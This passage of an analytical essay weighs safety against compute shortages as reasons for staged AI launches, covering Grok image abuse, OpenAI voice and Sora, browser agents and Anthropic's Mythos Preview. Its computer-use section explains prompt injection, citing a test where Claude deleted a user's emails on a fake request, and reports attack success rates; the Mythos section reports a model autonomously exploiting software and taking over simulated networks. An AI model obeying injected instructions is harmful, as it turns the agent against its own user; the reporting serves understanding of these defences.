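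The abuse continued. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 of these. A human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or 3% of those analysed, a user had asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person pictured, so they may have consented.

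The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. Having payment details on file evidently did not deter these users, but the sample begins almost six weeks after the paywall, so it can't show how much abuse the paywall prevented. Fontana and colleagues also cite an audit that argued the paid tier made money from the feature without addressing the risk.

By 19 March xAI had also put image generation in the Grok app and on its website behind a paywall. Three teenagers had sued the company on 16 March over sexualised images, so preventing harm was again a plausible motive. But the new paywall ended the free access that had been the best evidence against a chip shortage. The January paywall was almost certainly a reaction to the scandal, while the later one could have been about harm, computing costs or revenue.

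### Adding up the clues

Any single test can fail, so an observer has to combine several. Lippolis describes how Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner treated a constraint like an illness, with a prior probability and symptoms that make it more or less likely. The economist Avinash Dixit suggested a table of causes, their prior probabilities and their effects. Nobody has collected such figures for AI launches, so the numbers below are invented.

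Suppose a company gives a tool that animates photographs to only 5,000 people. An observer considers two explanations, unfinished safeguards and a shortage of chips. Because video needs a lot of computing, the observer initially considers a shortage twice as likely, so the prior odds of safety are 1 to 2, or 0.5. The observer then finds three clues. The likelihood ratio for each clue is the chance of seeing it if safety is the cause, divided by the chance of seeing it if a chip shortage is the cause.

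| Invented clue | Chance if safety is the cause | Chance if chips are the cause | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company says it chooses users by purpose | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| The company says it blocks photographs of real people | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A rival with more chips restricts its own tool | 50% | 25% | 2 |

If the clues are independent, the observer multiplies the prior odds by all three ratios:

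0.5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 12

Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 92% that safety is the cause.

However, both of the company's statements come from the same announcement. A company that is short of chips but wants to look careful is likely to include both. Once the observer has read that the company chooses users by purpose, the statement about photographs is less surprising under either explanation. Its ratio therefore has to come from companies that have already made the other statement. Suppose that 90% of them also say they block photographs of real people if safety is the cause, and 60% do if chips are. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.5:

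0.5 × 4 × 1.5 × 2 = 6

The probability is now 86%. If companies that make one statement always make the other, the second adds no evidence, and the probability is 80% instead. This problem can be hard to notice in news coverage, because ten articles based on one company post count as one source.

The observer could test the company's claim about its filter by uploading a photograph of a willing friend. If the tool rejects it, the observer no longer has to take the company's word that the filter exists, and the safety explanation becomes somewhat more credible. The company could have built the filter for show, but that takes more effort than just announcing one.

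The result also depends on the observer's starting estimate. An observer who initially thought a shortage ten times as likely would reach only 55% with the middle set of numbers. The calculation also ignores governments and unfinished products. A company might well choose users by purpose because officials told it to, so that clue could be strong evidence against a chip shortage without helping to distinguish the company's own caution from a government's demand. The clue about the rival would also lose its value as evidence if officials had made the same demand of both companies.

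### Public data and its gaps

Anyone can collect a good deal of evidence without help from the developer.

| Public data | What an observer can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Status pages | When outages happened and how long they lasted | Often, whether heavy demand or a software fault caused them |
| Prices | What customers pay for speed, or save by waiting | What it costs to run the model |
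| Usage limits | Which plans and models the developer restricts | How many people reach the limits |
| Output speed | Whether answers slow down at busy hours | How many people the developer turned away |
| System cards and their dates | Which tests and safeguards the developer reports | When it finished them |
| Compute deals | The supplier, and often the size and a rough start date | Which models and uses get the chips |

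Output speed is the easiest of these to measure, for example by sending the same request every hour for two weeks. If answers slow down every weekday afternoon, the service is probably close to full. Steady speed is harder to interpret. A chip can serve more users without slowing down until it reaches a certain batch size, and a developer can keep answers fast by putting other people on a waitlist. A service with many idle chips and one with a strict waitlist may therefore respond equally fast.

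Observers who track only a model's base price can miss other price changes. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Axios reported that the company kept the base price the same but charged 75% less for reusing material the model had already processed. That is a large saving for agents that work through the same files for hours.

Compute deals are hard to add up. Anthropic's May announcement described the SpaceX deal in chips and megawatts, the Amazon and Google deals in gigawatts, and the arrangements with Microsoft and Fluidstack in dollars. Nearly 1 gigawatt from Amazon was due by the end of 2026, while Google's capacity would start arriving in 2027. The company said it trained and ran Claude on several kinds of chip, but not how it divided them between training and running the model.

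Even an outsider who knew exactly how many chips were set aside for users could not calculate how many people those chips could serve. The computing needed for each token depends on the model's size, and *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter counts of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 among the details Anthropic has not disclosed.

The most serious gaps in the public evidence are internal test results and chip allocations. A system card may show that a model passed a test but not whether it passed two days or two months before the launch. The developer knows how many chips it set aside for the launch and when they became available, but outsiders rarely see those records. Outsiders could settle many disputes if they knew when the model met the company's release standard and when the company had enough chips for the first users. Even those dates could mislead if the testers had slowed down because they knew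 the chips would be late.

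## Voice, video and computer use: three gradual launches

Outsiders can judge some steps of the voice, video and computer use launches, but not others, from several years of announcements, usage limits and safety documents. They have no record of when each feature passed its internal tests or how many chips it had.

### Voice

ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation in 2023, but it replied slowly. One model turned speech into text, a second wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o, which the company demonstrated on 13 May 2024, processed sound directly and answered in about a third of a second, roughly as fast as a person.

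OpenAI released GPT-4o's text and image abilities that day, even to free users, but held back the audio. It said it still had to work on the technical infrastructure, usability and safety. The app kept its old voice button. *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* (Willison, 2024) described people trying the old mode thinking it was the new one.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* (2026) give the dates of most of the later steps. The Star's *OpenAI rolls out new voice assistant to all paid ChatGPT users* (2024) covers the September launch, and TechRadar's *OpenAI is rolling out exciting new features for all ChatGPT users* (2025) covers the version for free users.

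| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI demonstrates the new voice mode and plans a small test within weeks |
| Late June 2024 | OpenAI postpones the test by a month |
| By 8 August 2024 | The small test is under way |
| 24 September 2024 | Plus and Team subscribers start to get the feature, a week before Enterprise and Edu |
| 19 November 2024 | Paying users start to get it on the web |
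| 12 December 2024 | Live video and screen sharing start to reach paying users |
| 25 February 2025 | Free users get a daily preview, which runs on a smaller model |
| 8 July 2026 | A replacement, GPT-Live, starts to reach all users |

### How the press reported the June delay

VentureBeat (2024) reprinted OpenAI's statement about the postponement in full. OpenAI said it needed another month "to reach our bar to launch". For example, it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content. It was also improving the user experience and preparing its infrastructure "to scale to millions while maintaining real-time responses". OpenAI therefore cited safety, product readiness and something close to capacity, without ranking them.

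Most of the coverage presented the delay as a safety precaution. VentureBeat gave refusals as the only reason. The South China Morning Post ran a Bloomberg article, *OpenAI delays advanced voice feature for ChatGPT*, under a subheading about safety issues, although the article's first sentence also mentioned serving millions of users. The Decoder attributed the delay to "safety reasons" and listed the other work afterwards. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fans Slam Delay of ChatGPT Voice Mode*, called the other two reasons boilerplate and thought OpenAI had "snuck in" the one about refusals, although the company had put it first. Only 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* printed the statement without singling out a cause.

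Four months later, some reporters made the opposite mistake when covering Altman's answers to questions on Reddit on 31 October 2024. According to CNBC's account, carried by NBC Los Angeles as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while* (2024), he mentioned hard decisions about computing when asked about GPT-5, and said separately that voice mode's vision feature had no release date. A TechCrunch article, reposted by Awesome Capital as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says lack of compute capacity delaying company’s products* (2024), linked the two answers, giving strained capacity as part of the reason for the vision feature's delay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO* then reported that the shortage would delay voice mode itself, which had begun reaching paying users five weeks earlier. The vision feature began to roll out six weeks after Altman's answers.

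### What OpenAI did before the voice launch

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and worked in four phases from early March to late June. In the last phase, 65 of them tested near-final versions through the iPhone app's voice mode. That phase ended about when the small launch was due, so its findings could well have caused the postponement, though OpenAI has not said they did.

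Some of the risks were peculiar to voice. A model that hears people might identify a stranger from a recording or guess at a speaker's intelligence. OpenAI compared an early version with the one it released:

| Behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a person by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Answers when identification is harmless, as with a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
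| Responds properly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

In rare cases during testing, the model also began to speak in the user's voice. OpenAI restricted it to preset voices made with voice actors, and built a classifier that monitors its speech in real time and cuts it off if the voice changes. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change. About 4% of its alarms were false in English, and 5% in other languages. OpenAI calls the needless cut-offs a product quality problem, so work on the classifier served both safety and quality.

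Ordinary safety training mostly carried over from text to speech. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in writing and 93% in speech, which suggests that the work still unfinished in June was on new problems specific to voice. But the system card gives no date for the early version, so OpenAI may have made most of the improvement before June.

A chip shortage is a poor explanation for that month's delay, because OpenAI was about to admit only a small group, which needs few chips. Its remark about scaling to millions fits the autumn launch much better. "Infrastructure" can also mean software. More chips won't necessarily remove a two-second lag, which is tolerable before a written answer but spoils a spoken conversation. Safety and product readiness together probably delayed the small test. Confidence in that is moderate, and nothing public shows which of the two OpenAI finished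 last.

The cause of the wait from August to late September is harder to judge. By August OpenAI had built filters to block music, and for the small test it also instructed the model not to sing at all. The Star reported that at the September launch the company said it had added new filters against requests for music and other copyrighted audio, so some of this work may have continued in between. OpenAI also had to prepare for a far larger group of users, whose requests could not wait in a queue. Tarantola noted that Google had opened its voice assistant, Gemini Live, to everyone less than two weeks earlier. This fits with a chip shortage at OpenAI, since Google had more chips, but Gemini Live may also have needed less computing power. Capacity was plausibly the limiting factor by then, though confidence in this is low.

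Free users waited another five months, apart from an experiment that offered ten minutes of voice a month. Their daily preview then ran on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI described as "more cost effective to serve", and Plus subscribers could use voice five times as much. The cost of serving free users very probably explains this stage, whether or not OpenAI was short of chips.

### Voice in 2026

OpenAI launched the next generation differently. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a model that can listen and speak at once, and OpenAI began releasing it worldwide the same day, with a smaller version for free users. Willison (2026) had already been using a preview for a few weeks. By the launch, more than 150 million people a week were speaking to ChatGPT, through voice conversation or dictation, so OpenAI knew far more about demand than it had in 2024.

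The safety testing had changed too. Besides impersonation, OpenAI tested how the model handled self-harm, psychosis and emotional reliance on AI. It also built safeguards that can redirect or end a conversation while the model is talking.

Since September 2026, Plus subscribers have had up to three hours of GPT-Live a day, those paying $100 a month up to 15 hours, and those paying $200 unlimited use. Limits like these point to computing cost or pricing. Developers had to wait until 10 September, 64 days after the ChatGPT launch, when OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) appeared. It stressed new controls over how the model speaks and acts, which suggests that product work caused the delay, though safeguards or capacity could have taken as long.

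OpenAI plans to retire the 2024 voice mode on 11 December 2026. It will keep the old model running for live video and screen sharing, which GPT-Live cannot yet handle.

### Video: ten months from preview to launch

OpenAI's video generator, Sora, had a longer wait and a shorter life.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI shows Sora and gives it to selected artists, film-makers and safety testers |
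| 9 December 2024 | Plus and Pro subscribers get a faster version, and OpenAI soon pauses new sign-ups |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI turns video off for new accounts |
| September 2025 | Sora 2 arrives in its own app, by invitation |
| 24 March 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will close Sora |
| 26 April 2026 | The app and website close |
| 24 September 2026 | The date OpenAI set for closing the API |

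Outlook Business describes the group that had the February preview, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) gives the closing dates.

In the October 2024 Reddit session, someone asked whether Sora was late because of the computing it needed or because of safety. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, cited both, replying that the company had to perfect the model, get "safety/impersonation/other things right" and scale its computing.

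The product that OpenAI launched six weeks later is better evidence than Weil's answer. OpenAI admitted in *Sora is here* (2024) that the model often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions, so the company had not waited for perfection. It had not solved impersonation either, since only a small pilot group could upload pictures of people. But it did have Sora Turbo, a version "significantly faster" than February's. According to the TechCrunch article, The Information had reported that the original needed more than ten minutes of processing to make a one-minute clip.

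Of Weil's three requirements, OpenAI had made the most visible progress on computing. Computing probably did the most to determine the launch date, though confidence in this is only moderate. Outside testers had also been attacking the model, and shortly before the launch OpenAI may have finished fixing the problems they found.

Sora remained expensive to run, and OpenAI wrote that it was still trying to make the technology "affordable for everyone". Plus subscribers could make up to 50 low-resolution clips a month, and Pro subscribers had ten times that allowance. TechSpot reported that Plus clips could last up to five seconds, so the monthly Plus allowance came to about four minutes of video. At the February model's reported speed, generating that much video would have taken about 42 minutes of processing for each subscriber.

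### Two restrictions on one day

ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* reported both main limits at launch. OpenAI let only invited testers make videos of real people, and it stopped creating new accounts because of heavy traffic.

The pause in sign-ups was almost certainly due to capacity. Lokmat Times quotes Altman admitting that OpenAI had "significantly underestimated demand for Sora" and would turn sign-ups on and off. The pause shut out anyone who had not logged in before, whatever they wanted to make. A shortage of chips cannot explain the limit on people's likenesses, because animating a photo of a neighbour should take about as much computing as animating one of a dog. Fear of deepfakes, or of lawsuits over them, explains that limit well.

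Capacity limited Sora again the following spring. The Decoder's *OpenAI disables Sora video generation as user surge overwhelms servers* reported that ChatGPT's new image feature had become so popular that OpenAI spoke of "melting GPUs". OpenAI stopped new Sora accounts from making videos but still let them make images, while giving existing subscribers more access. It was protecting its paying customers and cutting the heaviest use by newcomers, which a new safety concern about video would not have led it to do.

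OpenAI's reason for launching Sora 2 by invitation in September 2025 is less clear. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* presents the invitations as a safety measure, alongside a ban on uploading videos and limits on photographs of people. Invitations also limit the load on a company's servers, which OpenAI had good reason to want after two pauses. The upload limits were almost certainly for safety, but the invitations are about equally likely to have been for safety or capacity.

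### Deception, likeness, computing and copyright

People often ran several objections to Sora together, but they affected access in different ways.

| Concern | What OpenAI did | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Added visible watermarks and hidden data marking clips as AI-made | Little, since users could still make the clips |
| Likeness | Limited uploads of people and blocked sexual deepfakes | Most users went without one feature |
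| Computing | Set monthly allowances and paused sign-ups | New users had to wait |
| Copyright | Declined to describe the training data in detail, and later licensed Disney characters | No known delay |

PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024) reports that two OpenAI executives had earlier avoided questions about Sora's training data, with one saying only that it was "publicly available". No public evidence shows that copyright concerns changed the launch date, though a lawyer might have advised the company to wait. After Sora 2 came out, copyright holders complained about what users were doing with their work. In December 2025 OpenAI made a deal with Disney that covered more than 200 characters.

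### The end of Sora

Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power while all the leading developers were short of it. OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*, 2026). It also dropped its plan to put video generation inside ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

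Sora had also become less popular. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that downloads fell from 6.1 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in March 2026. Rivals had caught up, and OpenAI wanted its chips for coding tools and business customers. Sora's own load had probably fallen with its audience, so OpenAI seems to have closed it mainly because it expected to earn more from the same chips elsewhere, rather than because the service was running out of them.

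Estimates of Sora's cost vary too widely to show how much of this was computing. PixelMind AI's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on Sora* (2026) put the cost at roughly $1 million a day, while BGR's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Sora* mentioned reports of more than $15 million.

Neither safety nor copyright explains the closure well. The day before, OpenAI had published a post about strengthening Sora's safeguards, and the Disney deal had just given it permission from one of the most important rights holders. Sam Gregory of Witness, a group that campaigns against deceptive AI, was not sorry to see Sora go, but he told Field he was angry that OpenAI had closed it only for business reasons.

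OpenAI continues its video research for use in robotics. The nearest thing it has announced for ChatGPT users since then is a much more modest feature, short looping animations, which it began to offer on 4 November 2026.

### Computer use and prompt injection

An agent that operates a computer looks at the screen, chooses a click or a keystroke, and looks again. It reads whatever is on the page, including text from strangers. Language models receive the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, and they cannot reliably distinguish which instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in any web page, email or form, which is the prompt injection attack described earlier for Siri. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude deleted emails without asking the user after a fake message from an employer requested it for "mailbox hygiene".

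All this looking is expensive. Suppose that each screenshot takes up 1,500 tokens and that the model rereads all the earlier ones at every step. For a task of 50 steps, it then has to read

1,500 × (1 + 2 + ... + 50) = 1,500 × 1,275 ≈ 1.9 million tokens

That is nearly as much as the coding job priced earlier at $25. The figures are illustrative, and developers can lower the total by discarding old screenshots or reusing work the model has already done. Even so, a few such tasks a day could easily use up a $20 subscription.

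Anthropic offered computer use to developers as a beta in October 2024. OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own browser in the cloud. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) give dates for the early steps in the release of a third product, an extension that lets Claude act in the user's own browser.

| Date | Product | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer-use beta | Developers |
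| 23 January 2025 | Operator | US subscribers to OpenAI's $200 Pro plan |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator | Users of ChatGPT's new agent mode |
| 26 August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan |
| 16 September 2025 | The same | 10,000 Max subscribers |
| 29 September 2025 | The same | All Max subscribers still on the waitlist |
| 24 November 2025 | The same, now called a beta | All Max subscribers |
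| 18 December 2025 | The same | All paying subscribers |
| 26 August 2026 | Claude in Chrome, "generally available" | All paying subscribers |

The last two rows list the same people. The extension was already generally available in December 2025, by the usual meaning of the term. In August 2026, Anthropic added permission for Claude to take many actions without asking first.

### What the attack rates show

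Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. When Claude acted on its own, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new protections and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". If each attack independently has an 11.2% chance of succeeding, an agent that meets six has about an even chance of obeying at least one. Ordinary users faced much less risk, because most web pages contain no attack and the extension asked by default before taking risky actions. Still, Anthropic published a figure that could put customers off, and it promised to widen access as its safety measures improved.

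The 1,000-person limit was almost certainly a safety precaution. Even if every tester had kept a whole chip busy all day, the pilot would have needed only 1,000 chips, and real use would have been far lighter.

It is less clear why Anthropic admitted ten times as many people three weeks later. In November, Anthropic published results from a tougher test, in which an automated attacker combined many known techniques and could try 100 times in each setting.

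| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Sonnet 4.5 became the extension's default on 29 September, when Anthropic gave access to everyone left on the Max waitlist. Under the original safeguards, the new model was no harder to attack than Sonnet 4. Anthropic's release notes for that month list new features but no new attack results. The company later wrote that it first deployed detectors that scan web content, an important part of its improved defences, with Opus 4.5 in November. Anthropic may have taken the September steps because the first users had had little trouble over the previous few weeks, which is a legitimate part of a staged release, but nobody outside the company can tell.

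The evidence for a safety explanation is much stronger for the November step. Attack rates fell by about four-fifths, and Anthropic wrote that the improvements had informed its decision to admit all Max subscribers. Most of the drop came from the safeguards, since they helped the older models almost as much as the new one. Safety was probably the main limit on access until then (moderate to high confidence).

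Later tests suggest that standard was lower than it seemed. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* introduced stronger attacks devised by professional testers, which succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. A company can meet its safety requirement and still find, nine months later, that its test was too easy. Because the tests changed, the published percentages don't show one continuous decline.

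By August 2026, an added classifier checked each action against the user's request. With it, no attack in the new test succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic gave these defences as its reason for general availability, and they explain the extra autonomy well.

### Why the dearest plans came first

Prompt injection threatens a subscriber who pays $20 a month as much as one who pays $200. Checking customers' identities hardly helps, because the attacker is someone else. If injection was the worry, releasing to a small random sample of subscribers from every plan would have been just as safe.

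OpenAI explained in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it was starting small "to ensure a safe and iterative rollout" and would extend Operator to cheaper plans once it was confident in its "safety and usability at scale". Safety is a reason to start with few people, and a $200 plan is a convenient way to limit the number, but safety doesn't explain why the first users had to be the ones who paid most.

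Cost better explains why the highest-paying subscribers got access first. OpenAI had to run both the model and the browser for every task, and users could start several tasks at once. Because subscribers pay a flat monthly price, a company can best afford to serve those on its most expensive plan. New features also help sell that plan. Safety is another possible reason, since subscribers to such plans may be more experienced. Anthropic did ask for testers who were comfortable with the risks and had no safety-critical systems, but it did not say why it looked for them only on Max.

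The last expansion of access to the extension is also consistent with mixed motives. Anthropic opened it to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to the cheaper plans 24 days later, without announcing better attack results in between. Safeguards that were good enough for Max subscribers were presumably good enough for the rest. The company may have wanted to watch a larger group for a few weeks, or to measure how much computing it used. In October it had made the faster Haiku 4.5 the default, which probably reduced the cost of each task.

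OpenAI followed the same pattern in autumn 2026. On 29 September it introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computer. It released them first to eligible Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and for the first month the dots' work did not count towards usage limits. OpenAI said it would announce terms afterwards, so it may have been measuring demand, much as Anthropic could with Fable 5. In November it began to let dots buy things for Pro users in the United States, who must approve each payment with a face or fingerprint scan.

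By then Plus subscribers could already use a model with computer-use abilities in OpenAI's work and coding tools. OpenAI reserved the agent that runs continuously for its more expensive plans. That agent is likely to be the most expensive to run, and it is also the most exposed to prompt injection while nobody is watching. Cost or sales probably determined which plans got access first, and caution determined how many people did. Confidence in the explanation for the order of plans is moderate at best, because neither company has explained its choice.

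### The three launches compared

| Stage | Voice | Video | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First small group | Safety and product readiness (moderate confidence) | Computing, with quality and safety also unfinished (moderate) | Safety, for the 1,000 users of Claude for Chrome (high) |
| Opening to paying users | Perhaps capacity (low) | Capacity, for the pauses in sign-ups (high) | Safety until November 2025 (moderate to high), then unclear |
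| Latest stage | Computing cost or pricing, for the daily limits (moderate) | Better uses for the chips, for the closure (high) | Cost or sales, for the choice of plans (low to moderate) |

Safety mattered most while few people had access, and computing capacity mattered more as access grew. This roughly matches the capacity formula, since a test with 1,000 people needs few chips for most features. Video is the exception because each clip took so much computing that a shortage could limit the launch from the start.

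The form of the safety restrictions also depended on who might get hurt. OpenAI admitted many people but restricted what they could make, because a cloned voice or a fake video mainly harms someone other than the user. With browser agents, the main danger is to the user, whose agent can be hijacked by prompt injection, so Anthropic limited how many people could use them. To outsiders, a limit on users looks much more like compute rationing than a limit on content does, which is one reason the browser agent launches are harder to interpret than Sora's ban on uploading faces.

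In all three cases, the developer left the most dangerous part of the product out of the launch. OpenAI released voice with preset speakers and Sora without most people's likenesses, and Anthropic blocked its browser agent from financial sites. Unfinished safety work on those parts therefore did not have to delay the rest. An observer who looks only at launch dates will underestimate how much safety concerns shaped the products.

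The European exclusions remain largely unexplained. OpenAI left the EU, the UK, Switzerland and several neighbouring countries out of the voice launch in September 2024, and left much the same group out of live video, Sora and, two years later, dots on the Pro plan. Limits on language support or chip supply are unlikely to have excluded much the same countries each time, so the cause was probably legal. But OpenAI named no law when it announced Sora and dots, and the announcements do not show whether a regulator had objected or the company had decided not to take the risk.

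## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it to only about 50 organisations, because the model was unusually good at breaking into software. Critics suspected that the company also lacked the chips to serve anyone else. In the argument that followed, people often confused the question of why 50 organisations had the model, rather than 120 or 200, with the question of why Anthropic did not offer it to every Claude user. Serving 200 companies takes far fewer chips than serving millions of people, so the two restrictions may have had different causes.

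### A leaked draft with two reasons

The public first learned of the model by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a mistake in Anthropic's publishing system had exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files. One was a draft blog post about a new model that was larger than the company's Opus models and that Anthropic believed was far better at hacking than any other. Because of the danger this posed, Anthropic planned to release the model first to organisations that would use it to fix their own code before attackers had anything as good.

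The draft also described the model as "very expensive for us to serve", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Fear of hacking therefore determined who would get access first, while cost was an obstacle to general release.

Both reasons deserve some weight, because Anthropic wrote the draft before anyone had accused it of hiding a shortage. But the draft was marketing copy, and the company told Fortune that the files were early drafts. An "expensive" model also doesn't necessarily imply a shortage of chips. A developer with idle machines might wait for a model to become cheaper to run because few customers would pay the original price. Still, Anthropic had named a condition for general release that was unrelated to hacking.

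### What Anthropic decided in April

In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to make the model generally available was "largely due to" the model's cybersecurity skills. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic had already, for the first time, spent 24 hours checking an early version for signs that it might damage internal systems before making it widely available inside the company.

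According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The company had judged catastrophic risks under that policy to be low. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release, but it was quite unsure of this.

A critic could take the footnote to mean that no safety rule prevented a launch, and a defender could reply that Anthropic was being more careful than its rules required. OpenAI had done something similar when it delayed the API release of GPT-5.2-Codex, a model below OpenAI's High threshold. The footnote is therefore little evidence of Anthropic's motive, but it does mean that the policy contained no threshold outsiders could use to learn what would have to change before a release.

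The first users joined through Project Glasswing and could use the model only for cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike among these users. It reports a price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free credits.

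In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped eventually to offer models of the same class "at scale", once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it would first try the safeguards on a less capable Opus model. Willison found the security risks credible and thought that giving defenders a head start justified the delay.

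That passage leaves out efficiency, the condition in the leaked draft. Anthropic may have dropped the condition because it would have distracted from the security message, or because the company no longer intended to release this model to everyone. Waiting for a successor would solve both the efficiency and security problems if the successor was cheaper to run and better protected.

### The case for a shortage

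Ben Thompson of Stratechery applied the opportunity cost argument to Mythos Preview the week after the launch. Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing models, and Thompson thought a release to subscribers would make the compute shortage much worse.

Thompson also suggested that Anthropic wanted to prevent distillation by rivals. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Limiting the model to known partners would make such copying much harder and help Anthropic keep its prices high. Thompson still supported letting defenders use the model first, and thought that if Mythos was not a major threat, some later model would be.

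OpenAI made the capacity argument to its investors in a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the company sent it on Wednesday, the day after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI put its 2025 computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4, which it expected to grow to 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

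OpenAI's suggestion that limited computing had affected the Mythos release began as an inference by one analyst, Thompson, so the two are not independent sources. Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that OpenAI's memo cited Thompson for the suggestion. The memo must have used an earlier piece, because Thompson's longer article came out after the memo and quotes Bloomberg's report of it.

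OpenAI also had an interest in making a rival look short of chips, and it was estimating Anthropic's capacity from outside. Even if the estimate was right, the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 gigawatts does not show which company had more spare capacity, because OpenAI had to serve hundreds of millions of people, most of them on free plans.

Anthropic's growth is better evidence of a shortage. The company said its revenue was running at over $30 billion a year in early April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue had more than tripled in just over three months, while OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's computing capacity would not quite triple in all of 2026. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much computing a company needs, but Ghaffary also reports that Anthropic had struggled at times to keep its services online.

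A general release would have made this worse. Suppose that price is a fair guide to computing and that a share s of all Opus use moves to a model costing k times as much. The extra computing, as a share of what Opus already uses, is then

s × (k − 1)

| Share of Opus use that moves | Extra computing at Mythos Preview's price (k = 5) | Extra computing at Fable 5's launch price (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
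| 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 200% | 50% |

These figures leave out new customers and any extra work people would give a better model. If a quarter of Opus use had moved to Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have needed twice the computing it was already using for Opus. A company with frequent outages could hardly have managed that.

The Financial Times column *Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* reports a similar view from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thought Anthropic could not have met demand without restricting the model. The newspaper also cited unnamed sources who pointed to limited capacity. They may know more than Schneier or Thompson, but readers cannot tell whether they worked for Anthropic, a supplier or a competitor. The column concluded that outsiders could not tell caution from economic self-interest.

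Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, doubted a shortage explained the restriction. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought safety and capacity both contributed to it.

The calculation in the table shows that Anthropic would probably have had to ration a general release, but not that it would have refused one for that reason. The company could have sold Mythos Preview through the API at $125 per million tokens and let the price limit demand. Thompson's argument is therefore much stronger for subscribers than for customers who pay by use.

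### How dangerous the model was

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview, which matters because Anthropic's warnings would be poor evidence if only Anthropic had tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also ran the model on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

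The institute later tested the version that partners were using. The Decoder reports that this version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed.

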